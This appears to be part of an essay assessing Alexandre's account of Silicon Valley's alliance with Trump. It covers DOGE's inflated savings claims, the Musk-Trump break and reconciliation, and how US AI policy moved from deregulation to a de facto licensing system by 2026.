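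DOGE did much worse on money. Musk promised to cut $2 trillion. Allwork.Space (2025), summarising an analysis by the libertarian Cato Institute, notes that the target later fell to $1 trillion and then to $150 billion. DOGE's website ended up claiming $215 billion. For GAO's *DOGE Wall of Receipts* (2026), the auditors examined the $110 billion of this that DOGE attributed to ending contracts, grants and leases, and found some of the estimates wrong or unsupported. CNN's *DOGE claims of saving $110 billion are incorrect and unreliable, watchdog says* (2026) gives examples from the audit:

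- Of the 264 leases that DOGE listed, 108 were already ending before it existed.
- More than half of the listed contracts either had not ended or came with too little information to tell.
- DOGE claimed $1.7 billion from a defence contract that nobody had terminated.
- For 96% of the grant savings, DOGE gave too little detail for the auditors to verify its method.

ABC News' *DOGE’s claim of $110B in savings was vastly inflated* (2026) reports that $27.4 billion of the claimed savings never took place, and that DOGE formally ended on 4 July 2026. A Reuters analysis in KSL's *Federal workforce drops to lowest level in at least a decade* found that total federal spending rose by about 7% under Trump, and that even spending on federal salaries rose by 3%.

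If we take Alexandre's claim about the public sphere as a prediction, it looks right about staff and wrong about money. He was describing what Musk wanted, though, and Musk may have wanted more than he got. It is harder to say whether the private sphere benefited. Companies have less to fear from a government with fewer financial regulators and tax examiners. But the foreign aid agency and the Department of Education, which lost the largest shares of their staff, had little power over the tech industry. And when DOGE ended a contract, the immediate loser was often a private company.

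### Immigrant engineers and closed borders

In March 2025, with DOGE at its height, Alexandre told Le Monde that one could doubt whether the coalition behind Trump would hold for long. It ranged from a technology industry built on immigration to workers hurt by the loss of industrial jobs, who saw closed borders as the answer.

Most of the Valley's tech workers are immigrants, so the conflict is practical. A company that can't get visas for foreign engineers has to hire from a smaller pool and probably pay more. A voter who thinks immigration took his job or held down his wages won't see why engineers should be an exception.

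Alexandre's example was what he called a first clash, in late 2024, over Trump's choice of Sriram Krishnan, an Indian-born engineer, as a White House adviser on AI. Some of Trump's supporters said the choice went against his "America First" programme, and also attacked visas for skilled immigrants. Krishnan was already a naturalised American citizen, so the objection can't have been only about who gets a visa.

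Alexandre thought that J. D. Vance, by then vice-president, was crucial to holding the two sides together. Vance came from the Ohio middle class, had the backing of Silicon Valley investors such as Peter Thiel, and believed the tech elite and Trump's base could form a lasting coalition. Alexandre gives no example of Vance settling a dispute between them, so his account gives little evidence of how much influence Vance had.

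He also suggested that those who had joined Trump out of opportunism might not have expected such brutality, particularly on the economy. This point, made almost in passing, came closer to what happened next.

### The break of June 2025 and after

Musk left DOGE at the end of May 2025, going by the dates in Democracy Defenders Fund's *Trump and Musk* (2026). Musk and Trump fell out in public on 5 June, ten weeks after Alexandre's interview appeared. Oreskovic (2025) declared the alliance "officially over" that evening in *Which tech mogul will replace Elon Musk*.

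Scribner (2026), in *Trump backs Elon Musk in latest MAGA breakup*, says Trump and Musk fought over Trump's spending bill and his threats to cancel Musk's government contracts. He also lists their other disagreements over the years, about tariffs, climate policy and the investigation into the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, but does not include immigration. Musk had amplified anti-immigration rhetoric, so he was closer to Trump's base on that subject than Alexandre's scheme would suggest.

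Alexandre was right that the alliance was fragile, but he gave the wrong reason for its most spectacular break. His forecast was also vague enough to be fairly safe, since he gave no date and didn't say what would count as the end of the alliance. A fight between two men also isn't the same as a split between an industry and a voting bloc. Oreskovic spent most of his article on who might replace Musk beside Trump, naming Sam Altman of OpenAI, Mark Zuckerberg, Jeff Bezos and Tim Cook of Apple. All four had business that depended on the government's goodwill, and none had an obvious reason to leave because Musk had.

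By mid-August 2026 Musk and Trump had made up, and *Τραμπ* (2026), from the Greek news site Enikos, described the result as a $100 million alliance for the Republicans. *Trump respondió a Elon Musk por su distanciamiento de MAGA* (Rivera, 2026) reports that Musk acknowledged putting about $500 million into the congressional elections of November 2026, far more than he had spent in 2024. In October Trump had given him a National Medal of Science and called him a "national treasure", according to *What did Musk get from Trump?* (thatnoisytrump.com, 2026), an article its publisher wrote from press reports with the help of AI.

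The Democrats won control of Congress anyway. On 18 November Musk said at a New York Times conference that he was "not MAGA", meaning that he didn't follow Republican policy blindly, and that he felt "pretty foolish" about the money. Trump answered the next day that Musk was a friend with good intentions, but that people who veer from MAGA "don't do very well". Scribner notes that Musk had reportedly travelled to China with Trump that same week.

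The alliance looks more like a bargain that both men keep finding useful than a shared cause. Trump can threaten Musk's contracts, and Musk can pay for Republican campaigns. That makes Musk more like the opportunists in Alexandre's account than the inner circle of believers where Alexandre placed him. Musk may also find it hard to go back to the Democrats. Senator Ruben Gallego and Representative Yassamin Ansari, both Arizona Democrats, have suggested that Congress could investigate him next year even if he breaks with MAGA.

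## What the alliance means for the regulation of AI

Alexandre has said little about AI regulation. In the Le Monde interview, he spends two sentences on it in his answer about tech's quarrels with the Democrats. He says that a California bill to regulate AI caused controversy before it was withdrawn, and that the Biden administration launched AI regulation that Trump had promised to repeal. He doesn't explain what either would have required or which tech leaders objected.

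### The two rules he had in mind

The Californian bill is evidently SB 1047, which the legislature passed in August 2024. Governor Newsom vetoed it on 29 September; it was not withdrawn. The bill would have applied to AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write a safety plan, make sure they could shut the model down, and test whether it could help cause a catastrophe, such as a chemical attack with mass casualties or a cyberattack that did $500 million of damage. From 2026 they would also have had to hire an outside auditor every year, and the state's attorney general could have sued those who broke the rules. Newsom objected that the bill singled out models by size and cost, whether or not anyone used them for something risky.

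Biden's AI order of October 2023 required less. Developers of the most powerful models had to tell the government when they were training one, how they were protecting it from theft and what their safety tests had found. The order also directed officials to make cloud companies report foreign customers who rented computing power to train large models. It gave nobody the power to stop a release. Semafor's *How Trump won, and Biden lost, part of Silicon Valley* (2024) described the order as the product of a lot of collaboration with the industry, but noted that many in tech still saw the Biden administration as hostile.

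SB 1047 is a weak reason for leaving the Democrats. A Democratic governor vetoed it, and Nancy Pelosi, the former Democratic speaker of the House, had also opposed it. Musk, who was already backing Trump, said in August 2024 that California should probably pass the bill. Biden's order is a more plausible reason, since Andreessen traced his final decision to a White House meeting about AI in May 2024. But the order's reporting duties applied to a handful of large developers and cost an investor like him almost nothing, so he presumably feared the rules that might come next.

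### An investor in the White House

Lai and Lowenkron (2024), in *Trump names David Sacks as White House AI and crypto czar*, reported Sacks's appointment on 5 December 2024, a month after the election. The appointment made Sacks, one of the investors who had felt threatened by Biden's plans, Trump's adviser on AI and crypto, two of the subjects those plans covered.

Sacks held the post part-time. As a "special government employee" he could work no more than 130 days in any 12 months, according to Bose, who covered his departure for Reuters in March 2026. She writes that he presided over a loosening of Biden's limits on AI chip shipments to China. He then became co-chair of the president's council of science advisers. The Daily Signal lists Zuckerberg, Andreessen and Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, among the council's members. The council can only make recommendations, but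 Sacks showed two months later that he didn't need an office to reach Trump.

### A monopoly on the future

Alexandre's broader argument is about who gets to decide what technology is for. In his September 2025 interview with University of California Press, he asks which other worlds the Silicon Valley model prevents us from exploring. His examples are Sam Altman's search for trillions of dollars for OpenAI and Musk's view that Mars should be humanity's absolute priority. He says that if we accept the Valley as the only model to follow, we give its entrepreneurs "a monopoly on our futures". Because he sees the future as political, he asks whether we want to choose it democratically.

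He doesn't say what that would involve. SB 1047 might count, since an elected legislature passed it, but so might a vote to leave AI companies alone. He focuses on who should decide and offers little guidance on what a good AI law would contain.

His March 2026 review of Sébastien Broca's book is more useful here because it deals with whether law can restrain these companies. Alexandre complains that in Broca's history the law always ends up favouring the big companies. He objects that Californian courts have little in common with Texan ones, and that Broca neglects the conflicts between different levels of law. The companies' dominance depends on an institutional framework that keeps changing. For example, Broca describes how internet companies obtained special rules in the 1990s that limited their liability for what users posted, and lawmakers could repeal those rules.

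The economist Cédric Durand sees much less room for this in *Le techno-féodalisme est un Léviathan de pacotille*, written for Contretemps soon after Trump's inauguration in January 2025. He argues that public authorities could still look into what the most advanced AI developers were doing under Biden's order, and that its repeal ended that. He admits that the dangers of AI may turn out to be as exaggerated as its promises, but thinks the companies' wish to escape all public supervision is what matters. Durand isn't a complete fatalist. He recalls that American authorities stopped Libra, a cryptocurrency planned by Facebook, in 2021, but he doesn't expect Trump's government to do anything similar.

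### The easy part of the test

If many tech leaders rallied to Trump partly to avoid rules, and Trump repays his supporters, US AI policy should have become looser after he took office. This is an inference from Alexandre's account, as he makes no forecast about AI policy himself.

At first, the alliance led to looser regulation of AI. Loesel notes in *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook* (2026) that Trump rescinded Biden's executive order on AI within hours of returning to office. Looser limits on chip exports followed. In December 2025, Trump signed an order aimed at overriding state AI laws. The law firm Lathrop GPM treats this order as one of the foundations of his later AI policy.

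The repeal is weaker evidence of the tech elite's influence than it looks. Trump had promised it during the campaign, so the promise may have attracted tech leaders rather than rewarded their support. Ifri points out that his deregulation, which required agencies to repeal ten rules for every new one, also follows a Republican tradition of limited government. A Republican president without allies in Silicon Valley might well have done the same. To see the tech elite's influence, we need a case where they persuaded the administration to drop a rule it wanted.

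### Three phone calls

In April 2026 Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, announced Mythos, a model that could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, then suggested approving AI models much as the government approves medicines, according to CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*. Officials drafted a milder order, under which developers could volunteer to give the government access to powerful models up to 90 days before release. Trump was to sign it on 21 May in front of tech executives.

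Trump called off the signing of his executive order on AI after Musk, Zuckerberg and Sacks all spoke to him between the previous evening and that morning, according to Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026). He told reporters that he didn't like parts of the order and didn't want to get in the way of America's lead over China. One of Axios' sources said only "doomers" wanted the order, using a dismissive word for people who fear that AI will end in catastrophe. Semafor reported that the three men also won over staff in Vance's office, which fits Alexandre's view of the vice-president as a link between Trump and the Valley. Frazier and Rozenshtein observed in *AI Governance by Phone Call* (2026) that a few calls were enough to stop the order even though it disclaimed any mandatory authority.

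This is the best evidence for the inference, but it doesn't show "big tech" as a whole getting its way, because the industry was divided. Anthropic and OpenAI had both said they favoured the voluntary scheme, according to Fortune (2026). They were among the companies most likely to have to submit their models under the order, but they lost to people with better access to the president.

On 2 June Trump signed a revised version, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It directs the National Security Agency to decide which models can hack well enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order states that this section does not authorise mandatory licensing of new AI models. CSIS considered the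 cut from 90 days to 30 the main change from the earlier draft. It doubted that the order would change much, since the leading developers had already agreed to let the Commerce Department test their models, and concluded that the administration was still reluctant to regulate AI.

### The state takes two models away

That judgement lasted ten days. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls, which normally restrict the sale of sensitive goods abroad, to bar Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fortune (2026) reported that the ban covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. The company switched both models off for everyone, presumably because it couldn't check every user's nationality. On 30 June Anthropic announced that the department had lifted the controls and that access would start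 to return the next day, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said the government had spent the time ensuring Fable's "alignment" with American interests (quoted in Bove, 2026).

Next, on 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners because the government had asked it to. Altman called this "bad news". Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* says the company received approval for a full launch by 8 July. A CNBC article from that month, *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), reported that officials were deciding who could use new models early, which Anthropic and OpenAI had previously decided themselves. A White House official denied that the government gives approvals.

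Despite its alliance with the tech elite, Trump's administration has intervened far more forcefully in AI than Biden's did. Biden had asked companies to report their test results. Trump's administration made one company withdraw its best products and got another to hold back a launch. PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026) described an industry that had bet heavily on Trump as reeling, with some people in it yearning for Biden-style regulation.

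The Democratic-leaning Center for American Progress and *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank on the right, both criticise the result as a licensing system. The paper's writer had predicted when Trump signed the June order that the voluntary programme would turn out to be involuntary.

One explanation is that the alliance protects Trump's allies rather than the industry, which would fit Farrell's view that Trump rewards friends and punishes enemies. Anthropic had been in a legal fight with the Defense Department since February, and the administration was trying to designate it a "supply chain risk". But OpenAI had no comparable feud, and the government held back its model too. The other explanation is that the models were dangerous enough for security officials to persuade Trump, whatever investors told him. Both companies' models were unusually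 good at hacking, so these two cases can't show which explanation is right. We would learn more from how the government treated a model with the same abilities from Musk's or Zuckerberg's company.

Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* describes Trump's preferred way of governing as broad executive discretion that bypasses ordinary rule-making, which could explain both the loosening and the crackdown. Repealing Biden's order removed a rule, but the president can still intervene without one. Tech leaders who objected to rules may have underestimated how much rules also protect companies by letting them know in advance what the government can demand.

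Durand was therefore wrong to think that the state had given up its hold on AI developers, but its new hold is hardly democratic. The officials designing the voluntary framework were due to finish it in early August, and De Mooy (2026) reported that the White House would keep it secret. In *The Many Open Questions*, an October article in the legal publication Lawfare, Conner (2026) wrote that the framework remained unpublished, so outsiders didn't know which models it covered or who had access to them. In his earlier article for the Center for American Progress, he imagines an administration secretly giving the Republican Party early access to a new model before an election and denying it to the Democrats. He wants Congress to require disclosure and to let companies challenge restrictions in court. These measures would come closer to what Alexandre asks for than the May phone calls or the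 June ban.

### Promises with dates

The administration's next step was much gentler. On 29 September, two years to the day after Newsom vetoed SB 1047, Trump and six companies signed a voluntary accord on AI safety. The six were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns Musk's AI company, xAI. They met officials again on 3 December and agreed on deadlines, which The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report, sets out:

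- By 31 December 2026, each company should form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor the safety of its models. It should also announce how it will check that they don't get into computer systems in unexpected ways.
- By 31 January 2027, it should have minimum standards for these internal controls. It will also "aim" to have an independent committee of its board review whether it is keeping to the accord.

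The accord's use of outside auditors resembles SB 1047, but a developer that ignored the bill could have ended up in court. Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, notes that the accord has no penalties for missing a deadline. The inference would predict roughly this kind of oversight, which companies can accept because they largely run it themselves. Still, Musk's and Zuckerberg's companies have signed safety commitments four months after both men lobbied against a voluntary scheme. It is too early to tell whether any company will meet the deadlines.

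### Beyond Washington's reach

Alexandre's point about levels of government matters most outside the White House. In September 2025 Newsom signed California's SB 53, a lighter successor to the bill he had vetoed. It requires large AI developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. Trump's December 2025 order targeted state AI laws like this one, but a president can't repeal a state law himself. He has to persuade Congress to override it or a court to strike it down.

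He has even less power over European law. Since 2 August 2026 the EU's AI Act has allowed the European Commission to demand information from the developers of general-purpose AI models, test the models and restrict their sale. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. American tech companies had counted on Trump to resist such laws, but these powers took effect anyway. He can still threaten European governments with tariffs or other reprisals, which may make the Commission slower to use its new powers.
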